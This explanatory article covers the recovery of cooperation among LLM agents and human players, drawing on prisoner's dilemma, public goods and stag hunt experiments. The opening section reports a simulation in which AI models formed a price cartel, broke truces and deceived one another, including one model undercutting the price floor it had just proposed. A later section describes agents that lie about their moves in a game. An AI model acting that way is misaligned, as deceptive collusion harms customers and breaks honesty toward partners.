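# Can Cooperation Among AI Agents Recover After Trust Has Collapsed?

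## What do collapse and recovery of cooperation mean?

AI agents cooperate when each takes the action that is better for the group, even though another action would earn it more at that moment. This cooperation breaks down much as it does among people. One agent breaks an understanding, the others respond by doing the same, and all of them end up worse off than before. Some groups recover from this collapse and others do not. Economists and psychologists have long studied why in laboratory groups of people, and researchers now study the same question in agents built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

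For example, in a simulation that the testing company Andon Labs published in July 2026, a price agreement among three AI models collapsed after one of them undercut it by one cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on one street for a simulated year, each under instructions to make more money than the others. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the test, reports that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus emailed Sol, accusing it of manipulation, and then lowered its own price to $2.14. Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified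 (Сизов, 2026).

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that over all the runs Opus 5 broke eleven truces, GPT two and Kimi one. It also warns that a simulation does not prove how a model would act in a live business. The cooperation here was a cartel, so its collapse was good for anyone buying water. Cooperation always happens within some group, and people outside that group may have no reason to want it back. Not all models behave like these three. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a rerun with newer models, none of the sellers colluded.

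### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Researchers mostly study breakdowns of this kind in games simple enough to list the payoff of every choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore earns a player more whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). As a result, two players who reason correctly about their own earnings end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

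Repetition changes the calculation, because defecting now can lower a player's payoffs later. Suppose two players both follow a strict rule of cooperating until the other defects, then defecting forever. A player who cheats gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as 2 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which means δ must be at least 1/2. *The Memory Curse* (2026), an experiment with LLM agents, uses payoffs of 300, 200 and 100 in place of 5, 3 and 1. These give the same threshold, and the experiment's discount factor, which is equivalent to δ, is far above it at 0.99.

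This result shows only that cooperation is possible. Permanent defection is also stable under repetition, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate, so a long future does not by itself produce cooperation. The strict rule protects cooperation by ruling out recovery. After a single defection, even an accidental one, the pair earns 1 a round for the rest of the game. A rule that lets the pair return to cooperation has to punish betrayal somewhat less.

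When players know which round is the last, cooperation declines even if nobody has broken trust. In the last round, neither player has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That leaves nothing to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Economists call this unravelling. *SODE* (2026), a study of small societies of LLM agents, looks for it by recording the round in which each agent first defects and checking whether that round comes earlier from one game to the next. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran ten-round games and found that play moved towards defection at the end. Such a decline would also affect an attempt at reconciliation in round nine, so late rounds are a poor place to look for recovery.

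### The public goods game and its usual decline

For groups, the standard tool is the public goods game. Four players hold 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to every member, including the one who gave it. A player who contributes c tokens earns

(20 − c) + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

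If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free-rider among three full contributors earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, while the contributors each earn 24. Each token contributed leaves its giver 0.6 worse off but returns 1.6 to the group.

People at first contribute more than pure self-interest predicts. They give 40–60% of their endowment in early rounds and less as the game goes on, according to two surveys of human experiments cited in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). Contributions can decline this way even if no one becomes more self-interested, because many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute if enough others do or if they expect others to. In a group of four, suppose three members each contribute the previous round's group average and the fourth never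 contributes. If the three begin at 10 tokens, the average is 7.5, so they each give 7.5 in the next round. The average then falls to about 5.6, and by the tenth round each of the three gives less than one token. The single free-rider causes this decline even though the other three follow the same fairly generous rule throughout.

Cooperation does not always collapse completely. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) uses as its benchmark a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Cooperation dropped early and then levelled off. Over the whole game, participants cooperated in about 37% of rounds on a regular grid and about 40% on an irregular network. The payoffs were milder than 5, 3, 1 and 0, since a player facing a defector earned nothing whether they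 cooperated or not, and this may have helped sustain cooperation.

Collapse is more than decline: it is a lasting fall from mostly cooperative to mostly uncooperative play. The human pattern of starting at half the endowment and drifting to a quarter doesn't qualify, because the group was never mostly cooperative. LLM groups vary more than this pattern would suggest. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for fifteen rounds, with a multiplier of 1.6, and could join an institution whose members could reward and punish one another. Groups of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, contributed 18.7 tokens on average. Groups of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, abandoned the institution and slid to zero. Two versions of o3-mini stayed close to a fixed, middling contribution whatever happened, so they had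 no collapse to recover from. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are more useful as evidence that LLM groups vary than as a guide to how current models would rank.

### Four things that recovery can mean

A return towards the earlier level of cooperation can vary separately in size, speed and duration. Suppose average contributions in a four-member group have fallen from 16 tokens to 4. They could jump to 14 for two rounds and drop back, or climb to 10 and stay there for ten rounds. The climb benefits the members more, although the jump looks more impressive on a graph. When every member contributes one more token, each earns 0.6 tokens more, so compared with staying at 4, the jump gains each member 12 tokens and the climb 36.

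Brief rebounds in cooperation are common and can be mistaken for recovery. The best-known example is the restart effect, in which cooperation jumps when experimenters stop a repeated game and begin it again with the same rules. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also observed groups whose contributions rose and fell throughout, and someone who looked only at a few rounds of rising contributions could report a recovery. A new truce between the vending machine sellers may not have been a recovery either. One model broke eleven truces over a handful of runs, which suggests that the sellers repeatedly made new agreements and then broke them.

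Recovery lasts only if cooperation continues after whatever restarted it has stopped. Removing the original cause of the collapse may not be enough, because collapses often show hysteresis, meaning that they depend on past conditions and can persist after their cause is gone.

Repair between two partners is the easiest kind to observe. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests it in a game where two agents each pick an amount, much as two firms might choose how much to produce. The paper's profit formula implies that 3.75 each is best for the pair, that the agents end up at 5 each if both keep maximizing their own profit, and that 5.625 is the most profitable choice against a partner who stays at 3.75. In round 6 the experimenters forced one side to betray its partner by choosing 5.625, and the LLM agent opposite went to 5. In round 7 they forced the same side down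 to 2.5, a concession below the fair amount, and the agent returned to 3.75. One costly concession therefore repaired one betrayal within a round. Because the experimenters forced the concession, the test shows that an agent accepted one but not whether it would have offered one.

Cooperation is harder to repair in a group than in a pair, as the public goods game shows. A player in a pair who stops cooperating hurts only the partner who defected. In the group of four with one free-rider, a contributor who stops giving in protest lowers the free-rider's earnings from 44 to 36, but also lowers those of the two remaining contributors by the same amount, from 24 to 16, and raises their own from 24 to 36. Once everyone has stopped, each member earns 20. A member who then resumes alone earns 8, and two who resume together earn 16 each. Contributors do better than 20 only when a third joins, which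 brings them to 24, so two members can be fully reconciled with each other and still have good reason to give nothing.

### Trust can return without cooperation, and the reverse

Trust is the willingness to rely on another agent despite the risk of loss. Trust and cooperation often occur together, but they are distinct.

Cooperation can return without trust if something else sustains it. *CoopEval* (2026) compares several arrangements for getting LLM agents to cooperate, including contracts that the agents themselves propose and vote on. One well-designed contract was often enough to get all the agents to cooperate. When the game was simply repeated, the agents' written reasons for their moves frequently mentioned trust or influence over the other player. Under a contract, they hardly mentioned either, presumably because the contract made them unnecessary. An observer who saw only the moves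 would count this as a full recovery, but cooperation might not last once the contract lapsed.

Conversely, trust can return without mutual cooperation. A player in the prisoner's dilemma who goes back to cooperating after a run of mutual defection accepts the risk of earning 0 instead of 1, which is trust in the behavioural sense. If the other player defects and earns 5, trust has returned on one side but mutual cooperation has not.

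Researchers could measure trust by asking the agents about it. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), each agent rates every other player's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 after a round. But what agents say in these games can be false. In the paper's sample round, five agents announce that they will order the cheap meal, but one orders the expensive one and earns 6.8, while the four who kept their word earn 1.8 each. The trust ratings are also statements by the agents, so they may be unreliable too. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, instead measures trust by how often an agent pays to check a teammate's work, and finds that trust returns more slowly after failures than it first formed.

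### What an LLM agent sees and does

The agent in these experiments is a language model. In Huynh and colleagues' set-up, a program writes a prompt containing the rules, the round number and the full record of past moves and payoffs. The model replies in words, and the program extracts the move from the reply, calculates everyone's payoffs, updates the record and writes the next prompt. The basic payoffs are 10, 6, 2 and 0, double the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers repeat each game many times because the same prompt can produce different replies.

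The prompts usually avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect" so that a model is less likely to recognise a textbook game and repeat the textbook answer. *The Memory Curse* calls the moves A0 and A1, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues call them GREEN and BROWN.

An agent remembers only what the program shows it, and experimenters differ widely in what they include. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues show each agent only the previous round. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues show five rounds, with the other players' names shuffled each round. *The Memory Curse* examines how cooperation changes when agents can recall more of the past, and *SODE* shows agents the moves of the current match plus anonymous totals from earlier ones. These choices partly determine which kinds of recovery an experiment can find. An agent that sees only the previous round cannot respond directly to a defection from two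 rounds ago, although that defection can still affect it through the other players' later moves. When names change every round, two agents cannot repair their relationship because neither can tell which player wronged it.

Studies of people are still useful for understanding such agents because they suggest what to test. Chen's finding, for example, resembles an earlier one from psychology, that bad impressions outweigh good ones in people. But the resemblance needs checking in each case. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare LLM agents with human players in strategic games, and all of them report a measurable difference. The models were usually fairer, more cooperative, or closer to the theoretical prediction than people. But the o1-mini groups free-rode while other groups cooperated, so we can't predict how agents will behave just by adjusting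 the human figure upwards.

The network experiment offers the closest comparison. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had nine open models play the game that people had played, and the models' levels of cooperation differed considerably. The researchers then concentrated on Llama 4, because its average was closest to the human one. Its cooperation also dropped early and then levelled off, as people's had. But on the regular grid, individual people differed from one another far more than the Llama agents did (a standard deviation of 0.17 in how often each cooperated, against 0.07). The agents also followed different rules for responding to their neighbours. On the grid, as the number of neighbours who had just cooperated rose, the chance that a player would cooperate after defecting moved in opposite directions for people and agents. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random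 brought some of the figures closer to the human ones but did not remove the difference in rules. This difference matters for recovery because a collapsed group consists of players who have just defected, and whether it recovers depends on how they respond when a neighbour starts to cooperate.

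## Why does low cooperation persist once it has set in?

Two players stuck in mutual defection would both earn more if they both cooperated, but a player who cooperates alone earns 0 instead of 1. Game theory gives the exact probability of a cooperative response at which this risk becomes worth taking. That probability helps explain how a group can keep cooperating while conditions worsen, then collapse, and then keep defecting after conditions improve.

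### The critical belief

Suppose a player is about to start a repeated prisoner's dilemma and chooses between two plans: cooperate until the other player defects, or always defect. The partner has chosen one of the same two plans. If each round leads to another with probability 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average. The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 then give these expected totals:

| | Partner cooperates until the other defects | Partner always defects |
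|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the other defects | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

Trying to cooperate gains an agent 4 points if its partner is willing and loses 1 point if not. Trying is worthwhile if the probability that the partner is willing is above 0.2, a threshold called the critical belief. At 0.2, the expected gain (0.2 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 1).

For a general formula, scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual defection 0, lone defection 1 + g and lone cooperation −l. Here g measures the temptation to defect and l the loss from cooperating alone. Subtracting 1 from the standard payoffs and halving the result gives g = 1 and l = 0.5. Let d be the probability that the game continues after each round, and p the probability that the partner is willing to cooperate. The two plans then earn:

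- cooperate until the other defects: p/(1 − d) − (1 − p)l
- always defect: p(1 + g)

They earn the same when p equals

p* = l / (d/(1 − d) − g + l).

At d = 0.75 this is 0.5/(3 − 1 + 0.5) = 0.2, as before. It rises to 0.5 at d = 0.6 and to 1 at d = 0.5, where only a player certain that the partner would cooperate would have reason to do the same.

Suppose that d falls and later rises again, perhaps because partners leave more often for a while. The players initially expect cooperation with probability 0.8, and a collapse lowers that expectation to 0.1.

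| Continuation probability (d) | Critical belief | Players' belief | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.8 | Cooperate |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.8 | Cooperate |
| 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.8 | Defect |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | Defect |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.1 | Defect |
| 0.85 | just under 0.10 | 0.1 | Cooperate |

Cooperation survives when d falls to 0.6 but not when it falls to 0.52. Restoring d to 0.75, where everyone had been cooperating, then doesn't bring cooperation back. For that, d has to reach about 0.85. When d is between roughly 0.53 and 0.85, the same players in the same game will cooperate or defect depending on what has happened to them, which is called hysteresis.

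The formula applies when a player faces a new partner, or an old one who is ready to start again. The strict rule prevents a pair from recovering once their cooperation has broken down, whatever the value of d.

The measure predicts people's behavior fairly well. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, fitted it to earlier two-player experiments with 996 participants. The fitted rate of cooperation after the first round was 87% where the critical belief was 0.04, 37% where it was 0.33, and 16% where it was 0.69.

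### Why a low belief can last

Mutual defection produces no evidence against a pessimistic belief. A player who would cooperate with a willing partner but doesn't expect to find one makes the same moves as a player who would never cooperate. Two willing but pessimistic players can therefore defect against each other for a hundred rounds, each becoming surer that the other will never cooperate. Their caution is reasonable given what they believe, since with d = 0.75 and a belief of 0.1, an attempt to cooperate loses half a point on average. But each earns 4 points over a game in which both could have earned 12.

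*Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* (2026) simulates a similar trap, in which pairs of agents learn from experience whether taking part is worthwhile. Of 140 runs with identical settings, 93 ended with high participation, 45 collapsed and 2 finished in between. None of the 45 recovered when left alone. Upgrading the agents to a more sophisticated type halfway through rescued 35.6% of the collapsed runs, and upgrading one agent worked as well as upgrading both. Recovery required one agent to take part even though it estimated that doing so wasn't worthwhile, and a partner able to respond. The more sophisticated agents were far better at preventing collapse than reversing it, since pairs that had them from the start never collapsed.

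### People can revise their beliefs when the game changes

In the worked example, the players' belief stays at 0.1 while conditions improve. Vespa and colleagues tested whether people's expectations are this rigid by changing the group size halfway through an experiment.

Students played repeated games in pairs or groups of four, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Everyone earned $20 if all cooperated and $11 if all defected. A player who defected while all the others cooperated earned $29, and one who cooperated while anybody else defected earned $2. In the scaled payoffs, g and l are both 1, so the critical belief is 1/3. In a pair, this means a player needs to see at least a 1/3 chance that the other will cooperate. In a group of four, the player needs to see the same chance that all three others will cooperate. If the three decide independently, the player must expect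 each to cooperate with a probability of about 0.69, since 0.69 cubed is about 0.33. Cooperation is therefore much riskier in groups of four, although the dollar payoffs are the same.

After ten games, each with newly drawn partners, the experimenters changed the group size without warning. Among students who moved from groups of four to pairs, first-round cooperation rose from 18% in the tenth game to 60% in the eleventh, and it was still 58% in the twentieth. Most of these students evidently expected new partners to cooperate more often than people had just been doing. A student who expected the same 18%, well below the required 33%, would have kept defecting.

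Vespa and colleagues also found that earlier experience affected later cooperation but did not lock students into their earlier behavior. In the last five games, students who had started in fours opened with cooperation 64% of the time when playing in pairs, against 50% for students who had played in pairs throughout. Students who moved from pairs to fours kept cooperating for a few games. Their rate was 53% just before the change and 60% just after it, but fell to 17% by the last game.

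This is evidence against long-lasting hysteresis, but the conditions favoured recovery. The change was large, and everyone received new instructions at the same moment, so each student knew that the others had a reason to reconsider. Starting a new set of games may also raise cooperation by itself. And because the computer kept drawing new partners, students were not left facing the person who had just defected. In the published version of *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) point to other experiments in which behaviour was stickier because changes were small or gradual. Players have little reason to expect others to act differently if they don't notice an improvement, or don't know that the others have noticed it.

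Hysteresis appears in a related game, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. Romero's *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* derives when it should occur and confirms the resulting predictions with people in a laboratory.

Another part of the group-size study shows more directly that expectations were holding cooperation down. Students played ten matches of the four-person game without talking, then could chat freely before each new match. Cooperation in the opening round reached 99% with chat, compared with 3.5% by the end in groups that never chatted. In later rounds, cooperation with chat was 81%. Chat helped much less when players had no incentive to keep their word. When the experimenters lowered the continuation probability to 0.5, which raises the critical belief to 1, chat produced only 30% cooperation in opening rounds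 and 4% afterwards.

### Networks on which cooperation has to regrow

Low cooperation can also persist among agents that have no beliefs. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in changing environments*, simulated 120,000 agents that each played a mild form of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. An agent scored 1 for mutual cooperation, b for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. After each round, every agent compared its score with that of a random neighbour. If the neighbour had scored higher, the agent sometimes copied its move, and was more likely to do so when the difference was larger.

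The researchers slowly raised the temptation b until cooperation had nearly died out, and then slowly lowered it. On random networks where some agents had more neighbours than others, there was less cooperation at a given b on the way back than there had been on the way up. This is because cooperators in this model survive in clusters, where they earn well from one another, and those clusters broke up as b rose. One huge cluster held together until b reached about 1.16, then broke into about 160 pieces, and by about 1.8 only one small cluster remained. When b came down again, that cluster was too small to benefit from the occasional cooperation around it, and it did not start to grow substantially until b had fallen to about 1.6.

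The loop appeared only if cooperation came within about 0.2% of nobody or everybody cooperating. If the researchers turned back earlier, cooperation retraced its path exactly. Play was always reversible on networks where every agent had the same number of neighbours. It usually looked reversible on a third type of network too, where a few agents were very highly connected, and only about 5% of these networks showed a strong loop. But when the researchers added a rule that kept a handful of cooperators and defectors alive, cooperation could get closer to the extremes without getting stuck there, and every network of this type showed a strong loop.

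In this model, cooperation can therefore recover even from a deep fall, provided enough clustered cooperators survive to start the regrowth. The 0.2% figure doesn't apply directly to a group of four, where losing the last cooperator takes cooperation from 25% to zero. There is also reason to doubt that people behave like these agents. The model's results depend heavily on the shape of the network, but in the large human experiment described earlier, people cooperated about as often on a regular grid as on an irregular network.

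### Punishment can protect defectors too

*Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (Hintze and Adami, 2012) presents a model in which punishing defectors can make low cooperation persist.

Their agents play a public goods game in groups of five. Each contributes one unit or nothing, and the group shares the pot equally after it has grown by a factor r. Without punishment, a contributor gets back r/5 of each unit, so contributing pays for itself only when r is above 5. Now let every contributor also punish. In the main simulations, a defector surrounded by four punishers loses 0.8, and a punisher surrounded by four defectors spends 0.2. Putting these values into the model's equation shows that contributors do better than defectors when

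r/5 > 0.2 + (share of defectors in the population).

Punishment strengthens whichever group is already in the majority, because a rare defector meets many punishers, while a rare punisher has many defectors to punish and loses some payoff for each. If almost everyone contributes, contributors earn more than defectors as long as r is above 1. If almost everyone defects, contributors earn more only when r is above 6, a higher threshold than without punishment. At r = 4, contributors win if they start with more than 40% of the population and lose otherwise.

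Hintze and Adami then simulated 1,024 agents that inherited their tendencies to contribute and to punish, with higher earners leaving more offspring. Punishment allowed cooperation to take over at a lower r, and more frequent punishment made the switch more abrupt. When the researchers slowly reduced r, cooperation collapsed at about 4.15. When they slowly raised it from a low value, the population kept defecting well past that point. Punishment made the gap between collapse and recovery much wider, though a small gap existed without it. If the model is right, punishment should be better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. Experiments with people can test this prediction.

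The law enforcement model in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (2026) leads to a similar conclusion. Its simulated society stops obeying the rules when the share of its budget devoted to compliance falls to about 2.3%, and recovers only when that share rises to about 4.2%. Stronger sanctions lower both thresholds but widen the gap between them. With severe sanctions, recovering from a collapse takes nearly 1.8 times the budget needed to prevent it.

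Some of the gap between 0.023 and 0.042 comes from delay. The underlying thresholds are about 0.027 and 0.037, but the society reacts slowly near them, so the budget has already passed them by the time the change shows. Recovery is also slow, taking 80 to 90 simulated years even with a budget 50% above the one needed for rescue. Anyone who looked after ten years would conclude that the society was stuck, and a short laboratory experiment could be misleading for the same reason.

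### Two persistent states in Honduras

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) provides this section's largest body of evidence on persistence among people. It reports a public goods game played by 2,591 adults in 134 villages in rural western Honduras. The researchers randomly assigned players within each village to fixed, anonymous groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every player received 12 lempiras and decided how much to put into a pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally. Players did not know how many rounds there would be. A session paid roughly two to six days' typical cash income.

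Average contributions fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but the players diverged. A statistical model sorted them into a low state, with contributions of about 4 lempiras, and a high state, with about 9. From one round to the next, a player in the low state stayed there with probability 0.991, and a player in the high state with probability 0.974. Players in the high state were therefore nearly three times as likely to move down as players in the low state were to move up. At these rates, 92% of players who started low would never leave that state over the nine steps of a session, compared with 79% of those who started high.

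The share of high contributors at the start also predicted how much a village contributed at the end. Villages where more than about 60% of players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round usually ended with high contributions, and villages with a smaller share rarely did. Papamichalis and colleagues interpret this as a critical mass effect, in which enough early cooperators lead the others to cooperate. They recommend encouraging well-connected villagers to contribute early.

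But the same pattern could arise without any such pull. Some people may give more than others in every round, whatever their group does. In that case, a village that starts with many generous players will usually end with many of them, and an outside intervention to improve the start would change little.

Individual habits alone can produce the 60% mark, so it doesn't prove that cooperation depends on a village-wide critical mass. Of the 1,527 players who began as high contributors, 1,055 (69.1%) were high in the last round, and of the 1,064 who began low, 195 (18.3%) ended high. If each player followed these rates regardless of what others did, a village where a share s began high would have an expected share of 0.691s + 0.183(1 − s) at the end. This passes one half when s is about 62%, close to the observed mark. The players in each village were also split into several groups of five that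 never saw one another's contributions, so a village-wide critical mass had no obvious way to influence them during the game.

The pattern of changes from round to round also fits poorly with the tipping-point interpretation. Players who give more than the tipping point should give even more in the next round, and players who give less should give even less. Instead, Honduran players who gave more than 5.75 lempiras tended to give less in the next round, and those who gave less than that tended to give more. The paper's theory allows for a population that first gathers around a middle value and then splits, but the same drift toward the middle would appear if players with steady habits merely had some unusually generous rounds and some unusually stingy ones.

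The best evidence that the group causes a player to give more or less is an estimate that a player gives about one lempira more when the other members' average in the previous round was one lempira higher. To separate influence from coincidence, the researchers used what the others had given two rounds earlier to predict what they gave in the previous round. This works only if players had stopped reacting directly to the earlier round, which is a strong assumption in a fixed group.

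Two other results point to a weaker effect. In a simpler model that allowed for differences between groups, villages and players, contributions barely responded to the group's previous average. The researchers also used chance differences in group makeup, such as the number of men, who gave about 0.6 lempiras more than women on average. When a player's groupmates gave more for this reason, the player did not give noticeably more. These traits had small effects, so the test may have been too weak to detect much. The study shows clearly that low contributors tend to remain low, but it is much less clear that a poor start causes this.

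### Assigning a history at random

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning groups good or bad histories. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* (Al-Ubaydli, 2009) did this with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if enough others do it too. Cooperating paid $5 if most of the group cooperated and $1 if not, while the safe choice always paid $3. The expected totals in this section's first table have the same structure, so the stag hunt is a reasonable model of the decision to start cooperating.

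In the ordinary version, seven people played two rounds and then split into groups of three for a final round. All six groups with a good past stayed with the better outcome, and all six with a bad past stayed with the worse one. In the other version, three people played alongside four computers, which all made the same randomly chosen move and therefore controlled the majority. The computers then left. All nine groups with a good past reached the better outcome, but so did seven of the ten with a bad past. A bad past therefore reduced the chance of the better outcome by 30 percentage points when it came about by chance, compared with an apparent 100 points when the players had produced it themselves.

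Part of the difference came from the players. Those who made the safe choice in the first round were more risk-averse in a separate test, and a group of cautious people will tend to play safe again whatever its past. There were few groups, and the 30-point effect was only marginally significant. It may also underestimate the effect of a real collapse. The players knew that the computers had moved at random, so they could learn nothing about their partners from a bad history. After a real collapse, they would have watched those same partners defect, which is the kind of evidence that lowers a belief below its critical value.

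Lasting differences between individuals are easier to rule out with AI agents, because an experimenter can fill a group with copies of one model. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. One agent at a time saw which of two opinions each of the others held and then stated its own. When the group started evenly split on a question about gender, it reliably settled on one side. The researchers then added 35 agents programmed always to take the other side. The group switched, and it stayed switched after those agents were removed. On a question about energy, where the model's preference was stronger, even 225 such agents produced only a temporary change.

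This experiment shows that a population of identical agents can get stuck on an opinion because of its history alone. The agents didn't remember earlier rounds. Each saw only the others' current opinions, and that was enough to keep the population where it was, so wiping the agents' memories would not have brought the old opinion back. The experiment doesn't show that LLM agents get stuck in defection, because its agents had no payoffs, and an agent in that situation also has to consider what it would lose by cooperating alone.

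## Does a fresh start bring cooperation back?

Some of the jump in cooperation when Vespa and colleagues moved students into pairs may have come simply from starting a new set of games. Economists have known since the 1980s that contributions rebound when a failing game restarts, but they disagree about why. The cause determines where a restart would work. A rebound that depends on a shared future won't occur in a group that is about to disband, and one that depends on people misunderstanding the game may not occur among agents that understand it.

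### The experiment that found the rebound

*Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) examines two possible explanations for why contributions decline in public goods games. People may gradually learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. Or they may know this from the start, but give early on to keep others giving and stop as the last round approaches.

Students at the University of Michigan played in groups of five and received 50 tokens a round. Each token was worth one cent to a student who kept it, or half a cent to every member of the group if it went into a shared pot. Giving a token therefore cost the giver half a cent and produced 2.5 cents for the group. Thirty students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds. For forty others, a computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so they could not build an understanding with specific partners. Average contributions fell from 24.1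 tokens to 5.8 in the fixed groups and from 25.4 to 12.2 in the reshuffled ones.

Andreoni then surprised half of these students by telling them that they had finished early and had time for another ten rounds. In the fixed groups, the average in round 11 was only 0.2 tokens below that of round 1, even though students who had learned over ten rounds that giving doesn't pay had no reason to forget it at that moment. Six of the fifteen students in these groups gave the same amount as in round 1, five gave more and four gave less. The reshuffled students reacted much less. Their average rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 by round 13.

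Andreoni's experiment had only three fixed groups, and the money ran out after three of the ten rounds promised for the restart, too soon to see how long their rebound would last. Croson repeated the experiment with groups of four and a second set of ten rounds. *Partners and strangers revisited* (Croson, 1996) concludes that the results don't fit simple learning but are compatible with strategic play. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) compares the two experiments. Before the restart, fixed groups had given less than reshuffled ones in Andreoni's experiment and more in Croson's. Other studies' results are just as mixed. Of thirteen comparisons, five found that fixed groups gave more, four found that reshuffled groups gave more, and four found no difference. But in both Andreoni's and Croson's experiments, the restart had a far bigger effect on fixed groups than on reshuffled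 ones.

### How much a rebound is worth

Contributions typically decline again after a restart. *Cooperation over finite horizons* (Ambrus and Pathak, 2010) reports experiments at Harvard that were designed to test a theory of the restart effect and that show the whole course of a rebound. They used the four-player game described earlier, in which each player has 20 tokens and each token contributed returns 0.4 to every member. Players played six games of ten rounds. After most games, each group had a 25% chance of staying together for another game.

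Late in one session, sixteen players in groups that stayed together all gave nothing in the last round of the old game. In the first round of the new game, they gave an average of 10.9 tokens. Their average contribution stayed above 10 for four rounds, fell to 5.9 by the sixth, and returned to zero in the tenth.

Over the ten rounds, each player gave about 65 tokens on average. Each member earns 0.6 tokens more when all four give one more, so the average player earned about 39 tokens more than in a group that kept giving nothing. With full cooperation, the gain would have been 120 tokens. The restart raised giving immediately and recovered about a third of the possible gain, but its effect had disappeared by the end.

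These players knew that a restart was possible. That probably makes the measured jump too small, because a player who thinks the group may continue has some reason to keep giving in round ten.

The rebound can also happen repeatedly. Andreoni cites an experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which people played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time, and cooperation still rebounded after 25 of these games.

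### Three explanations

Economists have offered three main explanations of the rebound. They differ in what they predict for groups that change every round and for people who play with computers:

| Explanation | What the restart changes | Groups reshuffled every round | Computer partners that can't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic giving | The number of rounds in which others can give in return | No rebound | No rebound |
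| Renewed optimism | What players expect others to give | A rebound if expectations rise | No clear reason for one |
| Confusion about payoffs | Players try again at a choice they misunderstand | A rebound | A rebound |

Ambrus and Pathak's theory of strategic giving requires only two kinds of player: selfish players, who care about their own earnings, and reciprocal players, who give more when others give more. A selfish player may then give early to draw contributions from the reciprocal players later.

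Suppose each token a selfish player gives leads the other three to give half a token more in total in every later round. The selfish player gets back 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 tokens in each of those rounds. Giving the token cost 0.6 tokens, so the player gains only if more than three rounds remain after that one. In a ten-round game, the player gives up to round six, breaks even in round seven and then stops. The reciprocal players see this and give less too. If the experimenter then announces ten more rounds, nine rounds follow the next one, so giving is profitable again.

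The experiments support several parts of this account. Before a restarted game, 11 of 16 players predicted that their groupmates would give nothing in the tenth round. All 11 still gave in the first round, while there was something to gain from cooperating, and they gave more than half their tokens on average.

In other sessions, Ambrus and Pathak first had people play a gift-exchange game. They classed those who returned the least as selfish and those who returned the most as reciprocal. In the public goods game that followed, selfish players last contributed in round 5.2 on average, and reciprocal players in round 7.4. Selfish players gave 7.2 tokens a round in groups with three reciprocal members, but 4.8 in groups with only one.

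The weak point is that an extra contribution earns back less than half its cost in the next round. After a restart, players gave 0.73 tokens more in the second round for each additional token in the others' average first-round contribution. One extra token from one player raises that average by a third of a token for each of the three others, so together they give 0.73 more. The giver gets back 0.29 tokens, compared with a cost of 0.6. The effect would have to last for several more rounds to make giving worthwhile. Ambrus and Pathak think it probably does, but they do not estimate the later effects, because by then every player's contributions have influenced everyone else's.

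If the strategic account is right, a rebound is poor evidence that trust or goodwill has returned. A selfish player who gives in round 11 has the same motives as in round 10 but more rounds left to play.

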